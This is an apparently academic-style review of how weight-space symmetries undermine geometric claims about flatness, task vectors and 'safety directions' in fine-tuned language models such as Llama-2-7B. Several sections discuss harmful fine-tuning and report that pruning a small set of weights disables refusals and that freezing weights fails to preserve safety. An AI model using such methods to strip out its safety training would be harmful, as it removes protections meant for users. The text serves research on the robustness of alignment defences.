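Research on generalization, a network's ability to handle data it has not seen, ran into the same problem years before the work on safety directions. A popular hypothesis holds that networks generalize better if training ends in a flat minimum, where the training loss stays low when the weights move a little. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) objected that most definitions of flatness depend on the gauge.

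ReLU networks have a rescaling symmetry, which means that multiplying one layer by a positive number α and dividing the next by α leaves the network's function unchanged. This rescaling changes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves, from H to DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/α for the first layer and α for the second. The right choice of α can make the largest curvature exceed any number. For example, in the two-weight model with loss ½(uw − 1)², the largest curvature at a minimum is u² + w², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although both settings compute the same function.

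Other definitions of flatness fail for different reasons. If flatness means the volume of the connected low-loss region around a minimum, it is infinite for every minimum, because the region extends along the whole orbit. If it means the worst loss within a small ball around the minimum, one can shrink a layer's weights until the ball includes the point where they are all zero and the network ignores its input. Dinh and colleagues conclude that flatness can't explain generalization unless one first specifies and justifies the parametrization.

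The safety basin has the same weakness. If someone multiplies one hidden unit's up row by 1,000 and divides its down column by 1,000, the down matrix as a whole is about as long as before, so the layer-by-layer scaling of Peng and colleagues adds about as much noise to it. But the unit's signal is now 1,000 times larger, so noise in its outgoing weights has 1,000 times the effect. Rescaling like this can make the basin almost arbitrarily narrow without changing any of the model's answers. There is a limit to how much it can widen the basin, because the model is least sensitive to noise in some gauge. In the two-weight model with output 1, that gauge is (1, 1).

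#### Removing the symmetries first

One fix is to measure flatness on the quotient space, where each orbit is a single point. For positive weights in the two-weight model, this space is the line of possible products. Safety training moves the model from 1 to 1.32 along this line, and harmful training moves it back to 1.17. The two updates were orthogonal in weight space, but here they point in opposite directions.

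da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, extend this repair to the attention layers of transformers. They choose a metric that gives the same lengths everywhere on an orbit and discard movement along the orbit. Then they measure how much the loss can rise within a given distance, following the curved shortest paths of the new geometry instead of straight lines. They compared the result with adaptive sharpness, an earlier measure that corrects only for simple rescalings. The table shows how well each measure's ranking of models matched the ranking by generalization gap, the difference between performance on new data and on training data. A rank correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 or −1 means perfect agreement or perfect reversal. The last column gives results for two choices of metric.

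| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Sharpness on the quotient space |
|---|---|---|
| 50 small diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83, −0.86 |
| 72 image classifiers fine-tuned from CLIP | −0.41 | −0.71, −0.70 |
| 35 language models fine-tuned from BERT | 0.06 | 0.28, 0.38 |

For 35 models, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.12 in either direction, so the old measure showed no detectable correlation in the language models, while the new measure's correlation is probably real. This is the best evidence that symmetries hide information in practice. The signs of the correlations are harder to explain, because generalization improved with flatness in the language models but with sharpness in the image classifiers. Removing the symmetries made the measurement more consistent, but da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this reversal limits its use as a predictor until someone understands it.

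Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, study a case where one can write the quotient space down. If each hidden unit squares its input, the network computes

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ (wᵢᵀx)²

and depends on its weights only through the matrix Q = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ. Comparing two networks through Q avoids the question of gauge altogether. The product W_O W_V could play the same role for an attention head, even if each checkpoint has a different M. A study could compute a and h from these products instead of from the separate matrices. That would remove the largest source of ambiguity in Llama-2-7B, though not the rescaling of the gains or the rotation of the residual stream.

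*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) rebuilds the theory on the quotient space and defines flatness as the sum of the curvatures there. It proves that if small disturbances don't grow from one training step to the next, this sum is at most 2B/η, where B is the number of examples per step and η is the learning rate. Under further assumptions about the data, a small sum implies that the network generalizes. The theorems cover networks with a single output that fit their training data exactly, which are very different from language models.

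Removing the symmetries determines which models count as the same, but not how far apart different models are, so Miyagawa also has to choose a metric on the quotient space before defining flatness. Even on the line of products, one can measure a step by its absolute size or as a percentage. The steps from 1 to 1.32 and from 10 to 10.32 have the same absolute size, but the first is an increase of 32% and the second an increase of 3.2%.

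### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have applied these symmetries to safety-trained checkpoints and recomputed the safety directions. Quantization software can already apply most of the transformations to Llama models. A study could first rotate or reorder the base, aligned and harmful versions of Llama-2-7B in the same way. This should leave every cosine unchanged, so any change would point to an error in the code. The study could then rescale the hidden units of all three by moderate factors and recompute the cosines, the layers that *Safe LoRA* selects and the leading singular subspaces.

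Algebra is enough to show that some of these numbers will change, but not how much a realistic rescaling would change the refusals of a model repaired with *Safe LoRA* or trained with AsFT. If the harmfulness scores barely changed, the defences would be more robust to rescaling than the geometry used to justify them. We would expect that result if the defences work mainly by keeping updates small.

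## Does starting from the same model remove the ambiguity?

Most studies of safety directions compare checkpoints from a single lineage. The developer trains the chat model θₐ from the base model θ₀, and harmful fine-tuning of θₐ produces θₕ. Hidden unit 500 in some layer of θₕ is therefore the same unit as in θₐ after more training, and that unit developed from unit 500 in θ₀. Nobody reorders or rotates the units between checkpoints, so subtracting one checkpoint from another should compare corresponding weights.

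A rough estimate supports this defence. Each hidden unit in Llama-2-7B has a gate row of 4,096 weights. If safety training changes each weight by about 0.001, the row moves by about 0.06. With typical weights of around 0.02, the gate rows of two different units are about 1.8 apart, so after training each row is still about 28 times closer to its own starting point than to another unit's.

Arithmetic on such differences also works in practice. Gong and Xu cite a study that tested six merging methods on four open-weight language models, with twelve fine-tuned versions of each. In that study, only task arithmetic reliably improved performance. *LSSF* (2026) applies the same idea to safety. It computes a safety vector from a harmfully fine-tuned model, extracts the vector's low-rank part and adds it to models fine-tuned for other tasks.

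A more direct test is to align the models more closely before averaging them and see whether the result improves. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on several datasets and averaged the resulting models in pairs, first as they were and then after rotating one model's attention heads to match the other's as closely as possible. The rotation left the scores unchanged at 35.87 for classifying emotions and 60.88 for recognizing names, as one would expect if the heads already corresponded. In the larger DeBERTa, however, it raised the score for recognizing names from 27.54 to 31.31, and from 10.80 to 23.30 on an unfamiliar dataset. Starting from the same model may therefore not always remove the ambiguity completely.

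### A theorem about training from a shared start

*Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* (2026) proves a formal version of this defence. The paper compares two models fine-tuned on the same task from the same checkpoint, one in the ordinary way and one with 3-bit rounding simulated during training. The difference between their weights is a "quantization vector". Adding it to a model for another task often makes that model more robust to rounding.

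Let Φ₁ and Φ₂ be the functions that map a starting checkpoint to the endpoint of each training run, with the data order and all other randomness fixed. The theorem is that for almost every starting checkpoint θ, the endpoints Φ₁(θ) and Φ₂(θ) lie in the same gauge, so their difference is well defined. The paper extends this to ordinary task vectors, for which Φ₁ can leave the checkpoint unchanged. The proofs also have versions for the proof checker Lean.

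The first assumption is that the only exact symmetries training preserves are a finite set of reorderings. A separate theorem about AdamW supports it. With g for the gradient, and with squares, roots and divisions taken entry by entry, each AdamW step computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← aθ − b · m / (√v + ε)

Here m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square, β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the influence of older gradients fades, a applies weight decay, b is the learning rate, and ε prevents division by zero.

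A linear map S is a symmetry of these dynamics if training from Sθ always gives S times the result of training from θ. Suppose S mixes weights, so that one entry of the new gradient is pg₁ + qg₂. Its square is

p²g₁² + 2pq·g₁g₂ + q²g₂²

AdamW's v stores only averages of squared gradients, and no linear combination of g₁² and g₂² equals the middle term, 2pqg₁g₂. Either p or q must therefore be zero, so each new entry is a single old entry times some constant d.

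A rescaling is a symmetry of training with AdamW only if its constant is 1 or −1. Multiplying a weight by 2 halves its gradient, but AdamW divides the gradient by its typical size, so the step stays about the same. A symmetry would need the step to double along with the weight. This leaves only reorderings and sign flips, with no continuous family of rotations or rescalings.

This argument applies only to AdamW and similar optimizers. The proof assumes a finite symmetry group, but plain gradient descent preserves every rotation. The paper lists only reorderings of hidden units and attention heads as the remaining symmetries in its models, although sign flips and reorderings within a head can remain too. These also form a finite group, so the proof still holds when they are included.

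The second assumption is that Φ₁ and Φ₂ are piecewise real-analytic. Within each of finitely many regions, power series describe them, while operations such as rounding can cause jumps at the borders. For a reordering P, the proof considers

h(θ) = ‖Φ₂(θ) − PΦ₁(θ)‖²

This function is zero exactly when the second run ends at a reordered copy of the first run's endpoint. Unless an analytic function is zero everywhere in a region, its zeros there have no volume. For instance, x² − y² is zero only on two lines in the plane, and a random point almost never lands on them. Since there are finitely many reorderings and regions, the bad starting points together also have zero volume, or "measure zero".

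The third assumption is that no reordering makes h zero throughout a region. The paper does not prove this, but it is plausible because otherwise two different training procedures would have to end at exact reorderings of each other from every starting point in that region.

The argument treats weights as real numbers, but computers store them with finite precision, so a set of measure zero could still contain some checkpoints that a computer can represent. This matters little here because exact coincidences would still be extremely unlikely.

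The paper states the result for vision transformers, and its experiments cover 14 pre-trained models, including BERT and Qwen3-Embedding for text. None of the experiments involves a chat model or safety training. The proof should still apply to Llama models trained with AdamW, since their activation functions are smooth and AdamW again preserves only finitely many symmetries.

#### What the proof rules out

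The proof excludes only exact reordered copies, which is much weaker than showing that the models share "the same gauge". If someone swaps two hidden units of an aligned model and then slightly changes one weight, the result is no longer an exact reordered copy, so the proof doesn't exclude it. But subtracting the base model still compares the wrong units.

The same kind of argument would also cover two models trained from independent random starts. They too almost never end up as exact reordered copies of each other, yet their hidden units don't correspond. So the theorem can't explain why a shared start helps. The better explanation is that fine-tuning moves each unit only a short way, which anyone can check for a given pair of checkpoints by matching their units.

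AdamW can move weights along an orbit even though it lacks continuous symmetries. In the model f(u, w) = uw, the gradient at (2, 0.5) is proportional to (0.5, 2), which is orthogonal to the orbit's direction, (2, −0.5). But ignoring weight decay, AdamW's first step changes both weights by the same amount, along (1, 1). About a quarter of that step's squared length lies along the orbit, where small movements barely change the function. The difference between two checkpoints from one lineage can therefore include some movement that has little to do with behaviour.

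### Common coordinates are necessary

Gong and Xu used two identical checkpoints to prove that applying a different symmetry to each of two checkpoints generally changes their difference in a way that no single symmetry can reproduce. A task vector is therefore a property of two particular weight settings in common coordinates, rather than of the functions they compute. This is compatible with the theorem about quantization vectors, because starting from the same model is the usual reason to think that two checkpoints have common coordinates.

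### The angle still depends on the scale

Starting from the same model makes each difference vector well defined, but the angle between two such vectors still depends on the scaling of the shared checkpoint. In the two-weight model, rescaling all three checkpoints together changed the cosine of that angle from 0 to 0.83.

The quantization paper's own prediction about transfer uses a different angle:

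cos_H(u, v) = uᵀHv / √(uᵀHu · vᵀHv)

where H describes how the receiving model's loss curves. If the loss is approximately quadratic, the best multiple of a borrowed vector achieves a share cos_H² of the improvement that the model would get from its own training. For an ordinary loss, which depends only on what the model computes, a common rescaling changes H so that this cosine stays the same. In experiments on quantization, the Euclidean cosine also correlated with the benefit of adding a small multiple of the vector, but the correlation was near zero when the full vector was added.

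Even with a shared start, safety training may not have a single direction. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) compares LoRA adapters for different subject areas with versions retrained on the same material plus safety data. An adapter and its safer version had a cosine of 0.207. The corrections that made adapters safe in different areas had an average cosine of 0.028 with each other, and none exceeded 0.30 in absolute value. The paper also notes that cosines between individual LoRA factors depend on an arbitrary gauge, so the 0.028 average is strong evidence only if it wasn't computed from separate factors.

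### Matching models with separate origins

Two models trained separately, such as releases of a base model that each started from random weights, have no shared history to align their units. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that the straight line between two such models in weight space typically passes through a region of high loss. This barrier often disappears once researchers account for symmetries. They consider all the versions of one model that compute the same function and look for the one closest to the other model.

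For hidden units, this means finding the best reordering. With W_A and W_B for the same layer in the two models, permutation matching chooses the reordering P that maximizes

⟨W_B, P W_A⟩

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing items, solves this exactly for one layer. But reordering one layer's outputs also reorders the next layer's inputs, and solving all the layers together is intractable in general. Practical methods therefore update one layer at a time until the result stops improving.

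Attention heads need more care, because treating them as one large layer can mix units from different heads and change what the model computes. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, avoid this with TransFusion, a method that first pairs whole heads by comparing their singular values, which reordering leaves unchanged, and then matches the units inside each pair. A block's output must also be in the same order as the residual stream it joins, so TransFusion inserts a compensating permutation into the connection that bypasses each block.

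Rotations allow a closer match where no activation function stands in the way. For the value and output matrices of one head, the best rotation R minimizes

‖R W_V(A) − W_V(B)‖² + ‖W_O(A) Rᵀ − W_O(B)‖²

Rotations preserve lengths, so this amounts to maximizing tr(RC), with

C = W_V(A) W_V(B)ᵀ + W_O(A)ᵀ W_O(B)

If the singular value decomposition of C is XΣYᵀ, the solution is R = YXᵀ. Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding formula for attention layers and apply it to the queries and keys too. It doesn't work for the queries and keys in Llama, because RoPE allows far fewer rotations.

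*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) arranges the possible matches in a hierarchy that runs from reorderings through rotations to arbitrary invertible maps.

Closer weights don't necessarily make a better merged model. Zhang and colleagues averaged two pre-trained vision transformers and tested the result on images from ten categories, where random guessing would give 10% accuracy. Accuracy was 7.60% without weight matching and 10.22% with it. A more sophisticated merging method reached 32.08% without matching and 32.50% with it. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues had more success with two vision transformers trained from scratch on the same images. Permutation matching consistently lowered the loss along the straight line between their weights, though it didn't make the two models interchangeable.

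Permutations and rotations also can't correct differences in scale, because they preserve lengths. When Zhang and colleagues added a scale factor for each pair of matrices, the accuracy of the simple average barely changed, from 10.22% to 10.19%. A single factor still can't correct stretches that differ by direction, which the value-output maps allow.

### Moving task vectors between base models

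If matching recovers a real correspondence, a task vector τ from base model A should transfer to another base model B. To transfer it, one adds π(τ) to B instead of τ, where π is the map that aligns A to B. TransFusion computes π from the two base models without any data, so the same map should work for every task.

Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues tested this on two versions of CLIP, a model that connects images with text, pre-trained on different datasets. Before the transfer, model B classified satellite images with 49.0% accuracy. Adding A's task vector directly lowered this to 41.4%, while adding the matched vector raised it to 54.0%. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy started at 46.0%, fell to 24.0% with the direct vector, and rose to 49.6% with the matched one. Matching prevented the harm, but the gains were small compared with fine-tuning model A directly, which gave accuracies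 well above 95% on both tasks.

*Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (Kawamoto, Endo and Kera, 2025) reports much larger gains for another pair of vision transformers. The method replaces each layer's update ΔW with UᵀΔWU and learns the rotation U from 100 labelled images per dataset. Average accuracy over eight tasks was 51.8% before the transfer, 51.5% with the unaligned vectors and 71.9% with the aligned ones.

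However, these gains are weak evidence that the two models share a correspondence. Kawamoto and colleagues learn a separate set of rotations for each task, whereas a correspondence between two base models would be the same for all tasks. They also choose the rotations by minimizing the target model's errors. At these models' usual width of 768, each rotation has 294,528 degrees of freedom, so the method may largely be an unusual way of fine-tuning the target model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images did slightly better, at 72.9%. Repeating the experiment with a random update that has the same singular values would show how much the original task vector contributes.

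#### Transferring effects instead of weights

Models of different sizes are harder still, because their weight matrices have different shapes. *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers* (Rinaldi, Panariello et al., 2026) compares its own method, ARIADNE, with Theseus and BiCo, two methods that transport the weight update itself. ARIADNE measures how fine-tuning changed the source model's activations on a set of examples and rotates those changes into the target model's coordinates. It then computes a new weight update that reproduces them.

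The table gives average accuracy in percent. The image results cover eight tasks, and the language results use different sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

| Transfer | Target before transfer | Theseus | BiCo | ARIADNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image tasks, smaller to larger model | 73.87 | 75.59 | 77.05 | 84.54 |
| Image tasks, larger to smaller model | 66.95 | 66.94 | 68.09 | 78.96 |
| Following instructions, 0.5B to 1.5B | 25.37 | 32.64 | 32.17 | 43.52 |
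| Following instructions, 1.5B to 0.5B | 19.52 | 25.46 | 26.85 | 30.56 |
| Math, 1.5B to 3B | 73.90 | 72.93 | 73.31 | 75.05 |
| Math, 1.5B to 0.5B | 33.22 | 32.20 | 34.01 | 34.15 |

ARIADNE did best in every row, although its lead was small in math. Symmetry may explain part of this advantage. Rotating the source model's residual stream changes its weight update but not the activation change that ARIADNE transfers, because the rotation into the target's coordinates exactly cancels the first rotation. The two transport methods have the difficult task of working out how the two models' weights correspond.

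### Has anyone moved a safety direction this way?

No published study appears to have matched the weights of two separately trained language models, moved an alignment direction from one to the other, and shown that the second model then refused more harmful requests. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues ran the closest test, in which transporting the weights mostly failed to carry a refusal-related update between two sizes of Qwen2.5, while ARIADNE was more successful. *SafeGene* (2026) offers a reusable safety adapter, but only for models with compatible architectures.

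*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) reports a successful transfer without any matching. It extracts a safety vector with one entry per residual stream dimension and uses it to edit the weights. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct have residual streams of the same width, so each model's vector could be used to edit the other. Both models scored better on safety benchmarks with the other's vector, without significant losses in usefulness, and the 14B model became safer with the 32B model's vector than with its own.

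This is surprising, because if the two models were trained separately, nothing should make entry 500 of one residual stream correspond to entry 500 of the other. The models may share more of their training history than their different sizes suggest, or the edit may improve safety with many different vectors. Repeating the edit with random vectors of the same length would test the second explanation.

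## Is the coordinate system used in training special?

Comparing finished checkpoints gives no reason to prefer one coordinate system to another, but fine-tuning takes place in a particular one, in which the optimizer directly updates the weights. If Euclidean lengths and angles in these coordinates predict how training changes the weights, they are worth measuring even though a symmetry can change them.

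### What counts as a small step?

The goal of each training step is to find the small change d in the weights that lowers the loss most. If g is the gradient, the loss changes by about gᵀd, so the best d depends on how we measure its size. Limiting the Euclidean length of d gives gradient descent, d = −ηg, where η sets the step size. Using another metric G gives d = −ηG⁻¹g.

Adam rescales each coordinate separately. Its first step is close to −η·sign(g), which moves every weight by the same amount. If g = (3, 0.1), gradient descent moves the first weight 30 times as far as the second, while Adam's first step moves both about equally far. The sign step is the best one when the largest change to any single weight (the ℓ∞ norm of the step) is capped. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) cites several papers that describe Adam this way.

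Equivalent models can therefore learn differently. In the two-weight model with output uw, the settings (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both output 1. If training pushes the output up with a learning rate of η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent raises it to 1.21 from the first setting and to 1.435 from the second. One step of Adam raises it to 1.21 and 1.26, respectively.

A claim about where fine-tuning will take a checkpoint can depend on the coordinates and still be true. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can rely on such a claim because it controls the coordinates. But someone who has downloaded the weights can first rescale the hidden units, without changing any of the model's answers, and then train along a different path.

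### Rotations change what Adam learns

With gradient descent, rotating the weights rotates the gradient and the whole training path with them. Adam's training path follows a change of coordinates in this way only if the change consists of reorderings and sign flips. The theorem on shared starting models relies on this fact. For example, if the gradient is (3, 1), Adam steps along (1, 1). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (1.41, 2.83). Adam again steps along (1, 1), but in the old coordinates this step is (1.41, 0), 45 degrees away from the original step.

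Singh tested this by training pairs of small transformers on modular addition. In one pair, both models computed exactly the same function at the start, but one had a random rotation applied to each head's queries and keys. In a comparison pair, the models differed only by a perturbation of about one ten-millionth. After one step of Adam, the rotated pair's outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as the perturbed pair's. By the end of training, the rotated pair's products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56%. With gradient descent, the rotated pair stayed as close together as the perturbed pair.

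LoRA has the same problem. Rotating its two thin matrices at the start leaves the update BA at zero, but Adam then produces a different update. In Singh's experiment on text, the final updates were 0.28 apart, although the losses on new text differed by only 0.0008. If the starting entries of A are Gaussian, the rotated start is as likely as the original, so this effect is part of the ordinary variation between runs. A study that measures a harmful direction from a single LoRA run can't separate that variation from the effect of the harmful data.

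There is good evidence that Adam works better in ordinary coordinates than in random ones. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) trains a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights after mixing the coordinates with random permutations and rotations, and Adam does significantly worse. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) also found that random rotations hurt the training of transformers, but that some structured rotations preserved or improved Adam's performance. The ordinary coordinates are therefore not uniquely good.

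*How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) studies a simple classification problem in which Adam had seemed to have an advantage over gradient descent. When the data is rotated, even slightly, Adam's decision boundary is further from the ideal one than gradient descent's at almost all angles. The paper also gives a reparametrization that makes Adam's solution rotate with the data.

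These effects may be smaller in fine-tuning. When Singh trained rotated copies from scratch on text, averaging them increased the loss by 0.052 even after the best possible realignment. Averaging copies fine-tuned from the public GPT-2 weights did not increase the loss.

### Does training move along an orbit?

Gradient descent has no first-order tendency to move along an orbit. Guerrero (2026), in *Directions That Don't Drift*, gives a short proof. Let gₜ be a family of symmetries that starts at the identity when t = 0, and let v be the direction in which it initially moves the weights θ. Then

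L(gₜ·θ) = L(θ) for every t

0 = d/dt L(gₜ·θ) at t = 0, which equals ⟨∇L(θ), v⟩

The loss is constant along the orbit, so its gradient has no component in that direction. In a small attention model, Guerrero measured a gradient component of about 10⁻¹⁶ along the joint rotation of queries and keys, which is zero up to rounding. Rotating the queries alone is not a symmetry, and a projection that treats it as one removes useful gradient. In an image model, the component along query-only rotations made up about 24% of the gradient Guerrero measured.

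The proof works for any metric G, not only the Euclidean one. The steepest descent direction is −G⁻¹∇L, and its inner product with v under G is −vᵀGG⁻¹∇L = −vᵀ∇L, which is again zero.

Gradient descent also doesn't determine where on the orbit training starts, and it largely keeps the gauge it starts with. In the two-weight model, gradient descent with very small steps keeps u² − w² constant, because the two weights' contributions to its rate of change cancel. A model that starts with one large and one small weight therefore keeps that imbalance.

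Weight decay favors some points on the orbit over others because it pulls weights towards zero. Among the settings with uw = 6, the squared length u² + w² is 18.25 at (4, 1.5) and 13 at (2, 3), and it reaches its minimum of 12 when both weights are about 2.45. Under continuous gradient descent with decay at rate λ, the imbalance u² − w² shrinks at rate 2λ.

This pull is very weak during typical fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues fine-tune for three epochs, which is about 1,400 steps on GSM8K, with a peak learning rate of 0.00005 and weight decay of 0.01. Over those steps, decay alone shrinks a weight by less than 0.1%. Pre-training lasts much longer, so weight decay has more time to act.

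Weight decay also doesn't favor one setting over another of equal length, and most of the continuous symmetries in Llama-2-7B preserve lengths. This suggests measuring angles after moving one checkpoint to the shortest setting on its orbit and applying the same transformation to the others. Length-preserving symmetries would remain, but they don't affect the cosines. The cosines still depend on which checkpoint one shortens. In the two-weight model, the cosine between the safety and harmful updates is 0 if one shortens the base model and −0.07 if one shortens the aligned model.

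### Carrying the metric along

Kristiadi and colleagues have a different reply to the optimizer argument. Their rule for transforming the metric, which keeps angles consistent under a reparametrization, does the same for training paths, whatever the metric. Gradient descent in the limit of very small steps follows

dθ/dt = −G⁻¹∇L

In new coordinates with Jacobian J, the chain rule turns the gradient into J⁻ᵀ∇L, and the metric becomes J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹. The new path therefore follows

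dψ/dt = −(J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹)⁻¹ J⁻ᵀ∇L = −JG⁻¹∇L = J dθ/dt

which is the old path in new coordinates. For the change ψ = (θ₁, 3θ₂) and a gradient of (1, 1), the chain rule gives (1, 1/3). Multiplying by the inverse of the transformed metric gives (1, 3), which is the old step (1, 1) in the new units.

Ordinary software skips the last correction and steps along (1, 1/3). In the old coordinates, that step is along (1, 1/9), which is a different direction. So gradient descent in the new coordinates is equivalent to gradient descent with the metric JᵀJ in the old ones. The corrected version is exact in continuous time, but with finite steps and nonlinear coordinates it is approximate, and the error grows with the step size.

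A Euclidean claim about safety directions can therefore be consistent if it specifies the coordinates in which the metric is Euclidean, such as those of Meta's release, but consistency alone is not a reason to choose that metric.

The choice of optimizer could justify a choice of metric. Kristiadi and colleagues associate gradient descent with the Euclidean metric and Adam with one based on the average squared gradient. But most of the fine-tuning in this literature uses Adam or AdamW, so this argument doesn't support using Euclidean angles. For example, Ponkshe and colleagues trained with AdamW but split the updates using the Frobenius norm, which is Euclidean.

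Adam's own geometry isn't a convenient replacement. Its step divides by √v, where v is the running average of squared gradients, so one could use √v to weight each term in the inner product. But v changes during training and depends on the data. Rescaling also changes the result: if a weight doubles, its √v halves and the product of two updates to it quadruples, so its term in the sum doubles. The ℓ∞ description avoids v, but the ℓ∞ norm doesn't define angles at all. Any length that comes from an inner product must satisfy

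‖a + b‖² + ‖a − b‖² = 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖²

The ℓ∞ norm, which best matches Adam's first step, doesn't come from an inner product because it violates the parallelogram law, ‖a + b‖² + ‖a − b‖² = 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖². For a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the left side is 2 and the right side is 4. Without an inner product, the norm doesn't define what it would mean for a harmful update to be orthogonal to the alignment direction.

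### WSR-Tune changes the basis on purpose

WSR-Tune, the defence by Kim and colleagues, derives new coordinates for each layer from the layer's inputs on harmful prompts paired with refusals. With these inputs as the columns of H, it computes

HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ and W̃ = WU

The columns of U are orthogonal input directions, ordered by how strongly they occur in the safety data. The layer's function is unchanged because Wx = W̃(Uᵀx). Each coefficient in W̃ measures how strongly one output responds to one of these directions.

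The method then sums the absolute gradient of the safety loss for each coefficient, freezes the 10% with the largest sums in each layer and trains the rest. On the safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, this lowered the average attack score to 14.67, about 19 points below the score for freezing 10% in the original coordinates.

The new basis is a rotation of the old one, and a rotation can change which coefficients look important. If the safety loss has gradient (1, 1) for two weights, both matter equally. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the gradient is (0, 1.41), so only the second coefficient matters. Freezing that coefficient blocks the whole first-order effect on safety, whereas freezing one weight in the original basis blocks only half.

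Freezing a coefficient in the new basis constrains a combination of the original weights. When 10% of the coefficients are frozen, 99.9% of the original weights take part in at least one constraint, yet 98.2% of them can still change. Freezing 10% of the coefficients is therefore a very different restriction from freezing 10% of the original weights.

#### How much of the benefit comes from the basis?

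The gain is much smaller on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already trained extensively for safety. The table shows results after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

| Fine-tuning method | Average attack success (%) | Math accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 20.78 | 41.17 |
| Most sensitive weights frozen, original basis | 9.17 | 40.41 |
| WSR-Tune, 10% frozen | 6.90 | 38.99 |
| WSR-Tune, outputs reordered and signs flipped | 8.38 | 39.95 |
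| WSR-Tune, outputs randomly rotated | 8.21 | 39.65 |
| WSR-Tune, 1% frozen | 6.82 | 38.82 |

Freezing weights in the original basis already achieves more than four fifths of the reduction. Kim and colleagues included the two runs with altered outputs to test whether the output side of the basis matters. The run with reordering and sign flips also gives an estimate of noise. Those operations don't change which coefficients have the largest gradients, and they are symmetries of AdamW, so the result should have been identical in exact arithmetic, but it differed by about 1.5 points. The new basis beats the original one by 2.3 points, so this experiment is weak evidence that the new basis is better. The 19-point gap on the other model is much harder to attribute to noise.

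Changing the safety data had only a moderate effect on attack success. Kim and colleagues used the Circuit Breakers dataset as their main source, and attack success ranged from 6.08% to 9.09% when they used less data or took the importance scores from BeaverTails instead.

Kim and colleagues don't report two controls on the input side, a run with a random input basis and a run in the new basis with nothing frozen. The second matters because AdamW follows a different path in the new basis. In the original basis, an Adam step can change each weight in a row of 4,096 by about η. If the signs of these changes align with an input direction, the row can move by up to 64η along it. In the new basis, a single coefficient represents movement along that direction, and it changes by only about η per step. Training in the new basis might therefore protect the model's response to the most common inputs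 even with nothing frozen. Freezing 1% of the coefficients works as well as freezing 10%, which fits this explanation but would also fit if safety were concentrated in very few coefficients.

The protected directions are also not exclusive to safety. Kim and colleagues measured how much of the squared size of the layers' inputs lay in these directions, on examples not used to build the basis. In the new basis, the share was 53% for safety data and 36% for math problems, compared with 32% and 29% in the original basis. The new basis is more selective, but showing how much of the protection depends on safety data would require a basis built from harmless text.

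### Does safety sit in 3% of the weights?

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, found that they could disable the refusals of Llama-2 chat models by deleting less than 3% of the weights. They call these "safety-critical neurons", but each one is a single entry of a weight matrix. Their main score for an entry is

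|Wᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ|

averaged over examples, which estimates how much the loss would change if that entry became zero. Within each row, they take the entries with the highest scores on refusals and remove those that also score highly on ordinary instructions. Deleting the remainder raised attack success from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

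Rescaling doesn't change this score, because doubling a weight halves its gradient and leaves their product the same. It does change the plain gradient, which WSR-Tune uses. Rotation changes both scores. Suppose two weights are (1, 1) and their gradients are (1, −1), so the product has a magnitude of 1 for each weight. In a basis rotated by 45 degrees, the weights become (0, 1.41) and the gradients become (1.41, 0), so both products are 0. Rotating the residual stream mixes the entries within a row in this way without changing the model's behaviour.

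The deletion experiment does show that deleting a small set of entries in the released model's basis can disable refusals. But the 3% figure depends on the basis as well as the model. A suitable rotation can put the whole length of any one vector into a single coordinate. Even a random vector with Gaussian entries looks somewhat concentrated, since its largest 3% of entries hold about 19% of its squared length. Repeating the search after a random rotation of the residual stream would show whether the ordinary basis makes safety unusually sparse.

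Wei and colleagues also searched for directions instead of entries. They applied the singular value decomposition to each layer's outputs on safety data, then removed the parts shared with ordinary instructions. Deleting fewer than 100 of 4,096 directions, about 2.5%, also disabled the refusals. Like other results based on singular vectors, this one holds under rotations but not under uneven stretches of the value matrices.

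Finding the weights behind a model's current refusals doesn't guarantee protection against later training. Wei and colleagues froze 48% of the weights, starting with the most safety-critical, and then fine-tuned the model on 50 ordinary instruction examples. Attacks still succeeded 91% of the time, the same rate as with nothing frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old mechanism.

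#### Why neurons are more natural units

A neuron, meaning a hidden unit of an MLP, has a better claim to be a natural unit than a single weight or an arbitrary axis because of the activation function. Singh proves that a function that acts on each entry separately and commutes with every rotation must be linear. SiLU is not linear, so it singles out the hidden-unit axes.

Each hidden unit adds one term to its block's output, and the known symmetries either leave that term unchanged, relabel it, or rotate it along with the whole residual stream. Deleting the unit therefore has the same effect on the model's answers whichever of these symmetries is applied. The same holds for deleting a whole attention head.

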